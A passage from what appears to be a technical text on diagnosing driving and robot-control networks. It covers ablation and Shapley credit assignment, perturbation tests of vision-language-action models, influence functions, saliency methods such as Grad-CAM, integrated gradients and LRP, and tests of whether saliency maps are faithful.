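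An engineer who tested only the new data would conclude that data hardly matter. One who installed the new network first and then added the data would credit the data with 13 failures prevented. A common way to settle on one number is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a change's effect over every order in which the changes could have been made:

$$\phi_{\text{data}} = \tfrac12\big[(20-18)+(17-4)\big] = 7.5$$

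$$\phi_{\text{network}} = \tfrac12\big[(20-17)+(18-4)\big] = 8.5$$

The two shares add up to 16, but the Shapley value splits the shared 11 equally, giving 2 + 5.5 and 3 + 5.5. The four counts don't require an equal split. Dividing all 16 in proportion to what each change achieved alone would give 6.4 and 9.6, and no experiment could show which pair of numbers is right. The Shapley value is a reasonable convention for sharing credit because it is the only rule that meets a certain list of fairness conditions, including treating the changes symmetrically. The table is more useful for deciding what to do next, since it shows that making only one of the changes would achieve little.

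The counts are also less certain than they look. If each combination had its own 100 randomly chosen scenes, the choice of scenes alone would give the 11 a standard error of about 7. Using the same scenes for all four combinations would probably reduce that error, but differences between seeds would add further uncertainty.

*MOVER* (2026) contains a real comparison of this type. Its driving network summarises the scene in eight parts and either gives them equal weight or learns how to weight them. The other factor is a pair of extra training losses, for the car's position and its clearance from other road users. The figures are average distances from the recorded human path, in millimetres:

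| | Without extra losses | With extra losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 306.1 | 321.4 |
| Learned weights | 297.0 | 284.5 |

The extra losses helped the network with learned weights and hurt the one with equal weights. However, each combination was trained only once, so according to the paper this pattern could be run-to-run variation. The scores also come from open-loop tests.

### Who gets the credit for better driving

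Scores on CARLA's public leaderboard rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years, and each new system changed several things at once. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) argue in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that two minor details shared by nearly all the leading systems were critical to this progress. They changed one thing at a time, trained each version with three random seeds and tested every trained network three times.

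One of the details is how the car is given its route. The leading systems received target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. Jaeger and colleagues trained a network called TransFuser with either these points or plain commands such as "turn right". The car completed 84% of the route on average with target points and 56% with commands, a difference of more than three standard errors. With target points, it never strayed far from the route. When it drifted out of its lane, it steered towards the nearest point and returned to the centre. The driving score, which also counts infractions, was 39 with target points and 32 with commands, a difference of only about one standard error.

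In earlier work on another system, LAV, route completion improved by 50 points after the developers added a stage that refines the planned path. Only that stage received the target points, and Jaeger and colleagues think the points explain most of its benefit.

When the next point lay beyond a bend, the same tendency made the car cut the corner and drive into the oncoming lane. In one such case the network's map of the road was quite accurate, so perception had largely worked. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the problem came from a step that averages image features over all positions before planning. Replacing it with one that keeps the positions reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre.

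The program that supplied the demonstrations drove at one of four speeds, but the networks often chose a speed in between when they were unsure what would happen, which slowed them down. When Jaeger and colleagues had a network predict the speed separately and always use the most likely of the four, it hit 1.25 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.70 before. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, reduced this to 0.83, so some of the caution credited to the older design had come from averaging.

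*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) attributed some of the network's failures to the program it learns from. In CARLA, the demonstrations usually come from a program that knows the exact position and speed of everything nearby, including pedestrians hidden behind other objects. The network therefore learns from examples in which the car brakes for no visible reason, which is the hidden confounder of the previous section. Nguyen and colleagues limited the program to what the network's sensors could show, and made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The changed program drove no better than the old one. But the same network, trained on the same amount of data from it, scored 34.1 instead of 22.5 on long routes, a difference of about four standard errors. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) had also found that the driving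 style of the demonstrating program affects how the trained network drives.

Nguyen and colleagues then returned to the network's fixation on target points. Earlier work had attributed it to a weak representation of the scene, but it persisted with a stronger one. When they removed a small component that brought in the target point just before the output, the score rose from 34.1 to 40.7. Providing three target points instead of one raised it to 42.1, a gain that could be due to chance, although the same change clearly improved results on shorter routes. The weaker fixation also made cars less reliable at returning to the route after leaving it.

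They made these changes in sequence so, as in the invented example, the gains of 11.5 points for the teacher and 6.7 for the network depend on the order. Changing the network might have produced a larger or smaller gain with the old teacher.

### What systematic perturbation can localise

An engineer who can't retrain a network can still change its surroundings one factor at a time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, did this with ten vision-language-action models on simulated tasks for a robot arm. They varied seven factors, including the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position. These are some of the success rates:

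| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm start changed | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| The same without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

The first two rows come close to a controlled comparison of architectures. Without a wrist camera, the model did much worse when the main camera moved or the light changed, but no worse when the arm started in a different position. Fei and colleagues confirmed the wrist camera's role by blacking out images. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when only the main camera was blacked out, but almost never succeeded when both cameras were.

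The drops in performance show what a model is sensitive to, but not whether perception or decision is at fault. A small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model understood its instructions. Rewording them did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, but on one set of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all, and when Fei and colleagues named a different object, it usually went for the original one.

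Pairs of changes did more damage than the single changes would predict. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. The measure that Fei and colleagues use is negative exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{01}} < \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}$$

that is, when a change removes a larger share of the successes if the other change is already present. If two changes alone reduced success from 90% to 60% and to 45%, one would expect 30% with both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this kind of prediction.

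Two weaknesses that had looked similar responded differently to retraining. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so a lack of varied data had probably been the main problem there. With a changed starting position, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The architecture might be at fault, or the new demonstrations might not have varied the starting position in the right way. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 96.2% success with changed starting positions, which shows that the task itself is not the obstacle. But its model differs from OpenVLA-OFT in both architecture and training, so the result doesn't show which of the two had limited the older model.

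### The cost of retraining, and tracing behaviour to examples

Training the final network in *LEAD* took about a week on four graphics processors. Comparing two architectures on two datasets, with three seeds per combination, would need twelve such runs, plus the closed-loop tests. For models with billions of weights, few groups can afford to repeat the pretraining even once, so they usually vary only the fine-tuning, which can miss variation that comes from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each copy with 20 seeds, and found that the seeds at both stages affected which shortcuts the model used.

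Training-data attribution tries to estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. The best-known method, influence functions, asks how a behaviour $b$, such as the planned speed in one scene, would change if one of the $n$ training examples, $z$, were left out:

$$\Delta b \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla b(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z, \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives the direction in which the weights would move without the example, and the gradient of $b$ converts this movement into a change in behaviour. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the weights would move only slightly. For large networks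 $H$ is too big to compute, so practical methods approximate it.

Cupid, the method that traced a robot's failures to demonstrations in front of a white background, uses influence functions to estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's success in closed loop, rather than its effect on a single action. Retraining on the rebalanced data tested the estimate directly and took much less work than trying out many possible data sets.

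Scores for single examples can be misleading when many examples have the same effect on the model. In the invented dusk recordings, all 980 frames with brake lights together produced the shortcut, but leaving out one would change almost nothing because the others remain. Attribution also ranks only the examples in the training data. If the car fails because its recordings contain too few pedestrians on empty roads at dusk, the most influential frames may all show brake lights, and the engineer still has to work out what is missing.

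## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map shows which regions of a frame influenced a model's behaviour, unlike training-data attribution, which traces the behaviour back to training examples. Most saliency methods explain a single number, $f(x)$, where $x$ is the input. For NVIDIA's DAVE-2, that number is the steering value. Methods can define influence differently, so two of them can produce very different maps of the same frame without either containing a mistake.

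### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated the network as approximately linear near a given image $x_0$:

$$f(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The gradient $w$ contains one number for each colour value at each pixel, the rate at which the output would change if only that value changed slightly. A single backward pass computes all of these rates. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute rate among the three colours at each pixel. Bright spots mark pixels where a small change would change the output a lot.

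Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed the maps from its raw score for a class rather than the final probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. In a 2013 contest, the boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, even though the network had been trained only on class labels, without object positions. The gradients must therefore have contained a good deal of information about where the objects were.

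Gradients measure only how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels. If the evidence for a pedestrian is so strong that a car already brakes at full force, slightly dimming her pixels may not change the braking, and the saliency map can be blank where she stands.

### Covering or blurring part of the frame

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made larger changes. They slid a grey square across an image and ran the network again at each position. If $x^{(i,j)}$ is the image with the square centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the drop in output is

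$$O_{ij} = f(x) - f\big(x^{(i,j)}\big)$$

In one of their images, which shows a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of the right answer. If the ball stayed visible, the network answered "tennis ball". The method estimates what the network would have done without the covered part, which is the kind of counterfactual that diagnosis needs. But the estimate depends on how cleanly that part is removed, and a grey square adds edges and a colour of its own.

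For this reason Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small regions instead of covering them:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. The score for each location is

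$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac12 \big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the raw scores of all possible actions and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with only the current one blurred. Because the formula squares the changes and adds them up, the map shows that a region matters but not which action it favours. Greydanus and colleagues blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which for their frames of 80 × 80 pixels takes 256 extra runs. They found the results much easier to interpret than gradient maps. However, a dark coat on a dark street looks much the same after blurring, so a blank area there might only mean that the blur removed very little.

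### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with the last convolutional layer, whose activations still correspond to places in the image but respond to more complex patterns than edges. Each pattern detector $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of activations. The method first computes a weight for each detector by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ positions in the grid. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

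$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result shows where the frame contains patterns that tend to raise the output. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the "cat" score and the dog for the "dog" score, while some finer-grained methods gave nearly the same map for both. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, though. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 cells, and a distant pedestrian could easily fit into one.

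Selvaraju and colleagues point out that $f$ can be any differentiable output. If $f$ is a steering value and positive values mean right, the map shows only reasons to steer right, and an engineer has to compute a second map for $-f$ to see the reasons to steer left. Averaging the gradients can also hide features that control the steering. Suppose a lane marking on the left of the frame pushes the steering to the right, and one on the right pushes it equally to the left. The gradients for the lane-marking detector then cancel, so $\alpha_k$ is zero and the markings don't appear on the map.

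### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient can miss a cause. For example, let $x$ be the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian, and let the braking force be $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, so that the car brakes at full force once $x$ reaches 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the evidence is the only reason the car is braking.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use an equivalent function to motivate their method, integrated gradients. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of the evidence. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

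$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the braking function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the result is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which attributes all the braking to the evidence. With a baseline of 1.5, the whole path lies in the flat part and the result is 0. Both results are correct because the actual evidence made the car brake when compared with no evidence, but made no difference when compared with evidence that was already enough.

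The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions still add up to roughly $f(x) - f(x')$.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, suggests a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because it contains no objects and should give a score near zero. Neither reason carries over well to driving, since a black frame resembles a very dark night and the network may still propose a speed for it. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is also zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's completely black coat would receive no attribution, however strongly the network responded to her. The same street without her would be a better baseline if the engineer wants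 to know what difference she made. In occlusion, the grey square or the blur serves as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of desirable properties and argued that it was the natural choice among the methods that have them. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of properties that each single it out within a class of methods. Even so, other methods can give different answers that are also reasonable. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

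### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output value itself and needs no second image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as the total relevance and pass it back one layer at a time. Neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. It gets back a proportional share of $j$'s relevance:

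$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The total $z_j$ includes the bias of neuron $j$. Apart from what the biases absorb, the relevance in each layer adds up to $f(x)$. Positive values show evidence for the output, and negative values show evidence against it.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1 and no bias, then $z_j$ is only 0.1 and they receive relevances of 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, but half the relevance disappears. Another of their rules handles positive and negative contributions separately, so LRP is a family of methods that an engineer has to choose among.

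Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Training can reach the same behaviour through different internal numbers, as the two networks that braked at the same distance showed. Gradients and integrated gradients don't depend on such differences. Someone who wants to explain the behaviour needs a map that ignores them, but someone who wants to find out how one particular network works might not.

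*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on game-playing networks because LRP's maps were sharp and took less computation than repeated blurring. It adds up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, so that the totals can be compared between networks and tracked through training. It also repeats the main results with gradients and blurring, because there is no correct map to check a method against. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) extends relevance propagation to robot models that produce their actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It traces relevance through the vision-language part, the action-producing part and the separate input for the robot's own state.

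### VisualBackProp and the shift test

NVIDIA's team wanted maps that a car could display while driving. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, used only activations that the network had already computed. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer to get one map per layer, $\bar a^{(l)}$. It enlarges the deepest map to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two pixel by pixel and repeats this until it reaches the input:

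$$m^{(L)} = \bar a^{(L)}, \qquad m^{(l-1)} = \mathrm{enlarge}\big(m^{(l)}\big) \odot \bar a^{(l-1)}$$

A place stays bright only if every layer was active there. The deep layers determine what is relevant, and the shallow ones supply the detail. A map took 2.0 milliseconds to compute on average, compared with 24.6 for LRP, and the two methods' maps looked very similar. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappeared and the highlight moved to the right one. In another frame, according to the map, the network responded to other cars and not to the lane markings.

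The formula that makes this method fast contains activations but no weights, so a strongly active neuron counts even if the next layer hardly uses it. Bojarski and colleagues argue that leaving out the weights makes little difference when the convolutions are small. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that the method also leaves out the fully connected layers. Those layers are meant to act as the controller in NVIDIA's network, but the map would look the same even if they made no use of an object it highlights.

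In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested whether the regions highlighted by the saliency map controlled the steering of NVIDIA's network, PilotNet. They selected all pixels above a threshold on the map and widened the selection by 30 pixels. They then shifted the selected regions, the rest of the frame, or the whole frame sideways, and measured the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the selected regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole frame. Shifting the rest of the frame had a much smaller effect.

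This is much better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because the researchers changed the input and observed the response. It shows that the highlighted regions together largely determined the steering, but not which object in them did. The researchers also widened the selection to include surroundings that the map had not highlighted, and the map could have been wrong in individual frames without this showing in the median. The test would be more convincing with a comparison map, such as one from an ordinary edge detector. An edge detector uses nothing from the network, but it might also have passed, since moving all the edges in a picture moves the road.

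VisualBackProp maps can also help predict errors. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict the steering errors of their own copy of PilotNet. On gentle turns, the second network caught 42% of the errors above five degrees from the maps, but only 18% from the camera images. On the sharpest turns, it caught 68% with either input. These results are preliminary and don't include the rate of false alarms.

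### Attention weights

Most vision-language-action models are transformers. A transformer cuts each frame into patches and represents every patch, word or action as a token, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from the others, using attention weights that add up to 1. The weights from an action token to the image patches can be used as a saliency map, though not necessarily a reliable one.

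After a few layers, however, a patch's token also contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, account for this with a method called attention rollout. Each token also keeps its own previous content, so they average the attention matrix $W_l$ of each layer with the identity matrix $I$ and multiply the results for all $L$ layers:

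$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Suppose that in the first layer patch $q$ attends only to patch $p$, and in the second layer the action token attends only to $q$. The raw weights of the second layer give $q$ all the credit, but rollout divides it equally between $p$ and $q$.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence was singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of texts, they measured importance with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

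Rollout tracks how much information tokens pass on, but not what the network does with that information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) warns that the result does not describe exactly how the internal numbers change from layer to layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the map is also the same whichever output one wants to explain. If a single action token determines both speed and steering, rollout gives one map for both.

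*Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses rollout to decide which part of the image a robot's model should examine more closely. It combines 18 layers to compute how much each of 256 patches influences the action tokens, which gives a 16 × 16 map. The method has to leave out some tokens that carry information about the whole scene, because they don't correspond to any place in the image.

### When either of two inputs is enough

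Let $f = \max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 1$. Removing either input by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A method that removes one input at a time therefore gives both a score of zero. The same overdetermination made it hard to say whether fog or blur had caused a robot's failure.

This situation is common in video because an object usually appears in several successive frames. Let $a$ and $b$ be the evidence for a pedestrian in two stacked frames, and suppose that either is enough to make the car brake. Blurring her in one frame has no effect, so an engineer who tested the frames one by one would conclude that she played no part. To measure her influence, the engineer has to follow her through the frames and blur her in all of them. This also avoids making her vanish for a single frame, which would create an impossible movement that the network may respond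 to.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $a$ and $b$ half the credit each. The gradient of the maximum is undefined where $a = b$, which is true along the whole path here, but a smooth function that closely approximates the maximum gives each half the credit by symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that such approximations lead to the same attributions for networks that contain maxima. This equal split doesn't mean that removing one frame would halve the braking.

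*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) scores sets of image regions for planners with several cameras. It divides the images into small regions and builds an ordered list of them, chosen so that the list explains the planned path as well as possible at every length. If "explains" means that the network would plan the same path from the listed regions alone, the list for $\max(a, b)$ would need only $a$ or $b$. The other could then look unimportant, although it would have worked just as well.

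### Maps over time

If a network takes a stack of four frames as input, the gradient covers the pixels of all four and gives a separate map for each frame. Networks whose convolutions extend over both time and space combine neighbouring frames early on. *Saliency Tubes* (2019) weights the last layer's activations by their importance for one class, much as Grad-CAM does, and stretches the result to the video's length, width and height. That layer may have fewer time steps than the video has frames, so the map can be too coarse in time to show which frame mattered.

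Other networks carry a memory from frame to frame, so something no longer in view can still affect the output. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the car slows down anyway. Nothing in the current frame could explain this, so a map of that frame will highlight something else or nothing. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so a low score for a ball could mean the memory already held enough information about it. They tested the memory separately by shrinking its numbers by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect on the choice of action just before the ball reached the paddle, though they caution that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

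To find out which earlier frames matter, a method has to trace the memory back through time. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) did this in a single backward pass for networks with a recurrent memory, and distributed the scores over both space and time. *READ* (2026) needs only the forward pass. It applies to selective state-space models, which update their memory $h_t$ by multiplying it by one factor and adding the new frame $x_t$ multiplied by another. Written out, the memory at time $T$ is a sum with one term for each earlier frame:

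$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_T = \sum_{s \le T} \Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{T} A_k\Big) B_s x_s$$

Here the memory starts at zero. If $A_k$ is always 0.9, a frame from 20 steps ago still has 12% of its original weight. In a selective model, the factors $A_k$ depend on the frames, so a frame can also matter by causing the network to keep or discard its memory of earlier frames. The frame's own term in the sum doesn't show this effect.

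Published saliency maps often leave out the time dimension. *TuringPAI* (2026) computes integrated gradients for a driving model's planned path and shows them for all seven cameras, but only for the last input frame. The highlight around a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left is fainter for one version of the model than for the other. The version with the fainter highlight may have relied less on that person, or it may have relied on earlier frames instead.

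Maps of images also omit inputs that aren't images, such as the car's speed. Researchers usually rescale a map so that its brightest point is 1, which makes some part of the image look important even if the cameras hardly affected the plan. *GRAF-VLA* and Beylier and colleagues' work on simulated human movement therefore measure the influence of the robot's or body's own state as well as that of vision.

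### Choosing the output to explain

A modern driving network outputs a path with many points, so an engineer has to decide which number to explain. For the car that failed to slow at dusk, the planned speed is the obvious choice. A map for steering might highlight the kerb and the lane markings, and if it didn't highlight the pedestrian, the engineer would learn little about the braking.

*STAR* (2026) turns a robot's whole action into one number by measuring how far it points in its original direction. If $a(x)$ is the action and $\hat a$ is the direction of the action for the original image, held fixed, then

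$$s(x) = \hat a^{\top} a(x)$$

*Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) uses a similar product for models that output positions, and the log-probability of the chosen tokens for models that output actions as text. Maps of these quantities show what supports the chosen action, but they can hide a small but important part of it. If a path ends 30 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, moving its endpoint a metre forwards changes $s$ 30 times as much as moving it a metre sideways. A map of $s$ would therefore mostly explain why the car drives forwards, and would explain very little of why it moves left.

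With a planner that scores many candidate paths, like the one by Sun and colleagues, the engineer can explain either the score of the chosen path or the difference between two paths' scores. The selection itself has no useful gradient, because a small change in the image usually leaves the same path on top. Suppose a path at steady speed scores 0.80 and a braking path scores 0.70. The clear road adds 0.30 to both scores, while a pedestrian lowers the steady path's score by 0.02 and raises the braking path's by 0.05. A map of the steady path's score would show the road 15 times as prominently as the pedestrian. The road cancels out on a map of the difference, where the pedestrian reduces the steady path's lead from 0.17 to 0.10, so the engineer can see that the network responded to her, but not strongly enough to change its choice.

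Some planners, such as the one *RiSE-Drive* (2026) builds on, predict several sub-scores for each candidate path and merge them into a single score. If one sub-score concerns collisions, an engineer can compute a saliency map for that sub-score alone. If a pedestrian stands out on that map but barely affects the merged score, the engineer has reason to check how the planner combines the sub-scores.

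## Whether saliency maps reflect what the network computed

A saliency map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affected the network's output. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, researchers can't check this against a known answer, because they would not need a map if they already knew which pixels mattered. They use indirect tests instead, and a bad result can mean that either the map or the test is wrong. Suppose a map for the invented car highlights a distant vehicle's brake lights but not the pedestrian. If the network has learned to brake only for brake lights, a faithful map should look like this, even though it seems wrong to a viewer.

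### Scrambling the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer. After each step, they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. If a method gives the same map for the trained and randomized networks, the map contains no information about the training and can't help anyone find a fault in it.

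A second test compares a properly trained network with one trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of the training images right. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with what the images show, so the network trained on them has to memorise the images. If a method's maps look the same for both networks, the method can't explain how the properly trained one connects images with labels.

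Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while working back to the pixels, gave the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also gave the same maps. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

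With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for the output from evidence against it, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An engineer who displays only absolute values would miss this change. The shape survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. When the baseline is black and the gradients are random, the product is a noisy copy of the image.

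Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues show why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neurons around it are active. In a uniform area the same neurons are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active neurons changes and the gradient changes with it, so the map can show a convincing outline even if the weights are random.

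They did not test VisualBackProp, but its maps do not depend on the fully connected layers, so scrambling those layers would make the steering random without changing the map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the scrambling test depends on the pictures and the task. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both outline the object because the picture contains little else. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. On this evidence, the tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

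The two results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can respond to training, as the two-object images show, but its maps of ordinary photographs stayed the same after scrambling. Passing the test doesn't prove much, since a method that simply displayed the weights as a picture would pass. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular uses, and add that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture. A street scene contains many objects, so an engineer would do best to repeat the scrambling on the car's own network and recordings.

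### Removing the highlighted pixels

Another test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the network performs. But the network has never seen images with thousands of missing pixels, so it may fail because they are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the useful information.

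Their own test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network after removing pixels. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by a method's scores, replaced the top-ranked pixels in steps from 10% to 90%, and trained five new networks from scratch at each step. They repeated this for 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs. For gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, removing the top-ranked pixels reduced the new networks' accuracy less than removing random ones. An edge detector did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was also no better than random. Two of its variants did much better. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

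ROAR avoids unfamiliar images but tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose the car brakes only for brake lights, and the map correctly highlights them. If an engineer greys out the brake lights in all the recordings, a new network trained on them could learn to brake for the outline of a slowing car and do just as well. The map would then score poorly, although it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all copies of redundant information are gone, which is one reason they removed pixels in steps.

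*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels. If a map traces a pedestrian exactly, removing those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a pedestrian. A vaguer map that removes a shapeless area around her reveals less about what was there, so it may get a better score.

Experiments confirm that ROAR favours blurry maps. On small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's finished maps raised their ROAR score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Smoothing a finished map can't add information about the network, so the higher score reflects a flaw in the test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurriness in both ROAR and a related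 test called ROAD. This bias may also explain part of Hooker and colleagues' results. The two variants that did well tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels, which a new network can often guess from their neighbours.

### Adding the same function to every score

A classifier computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

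$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

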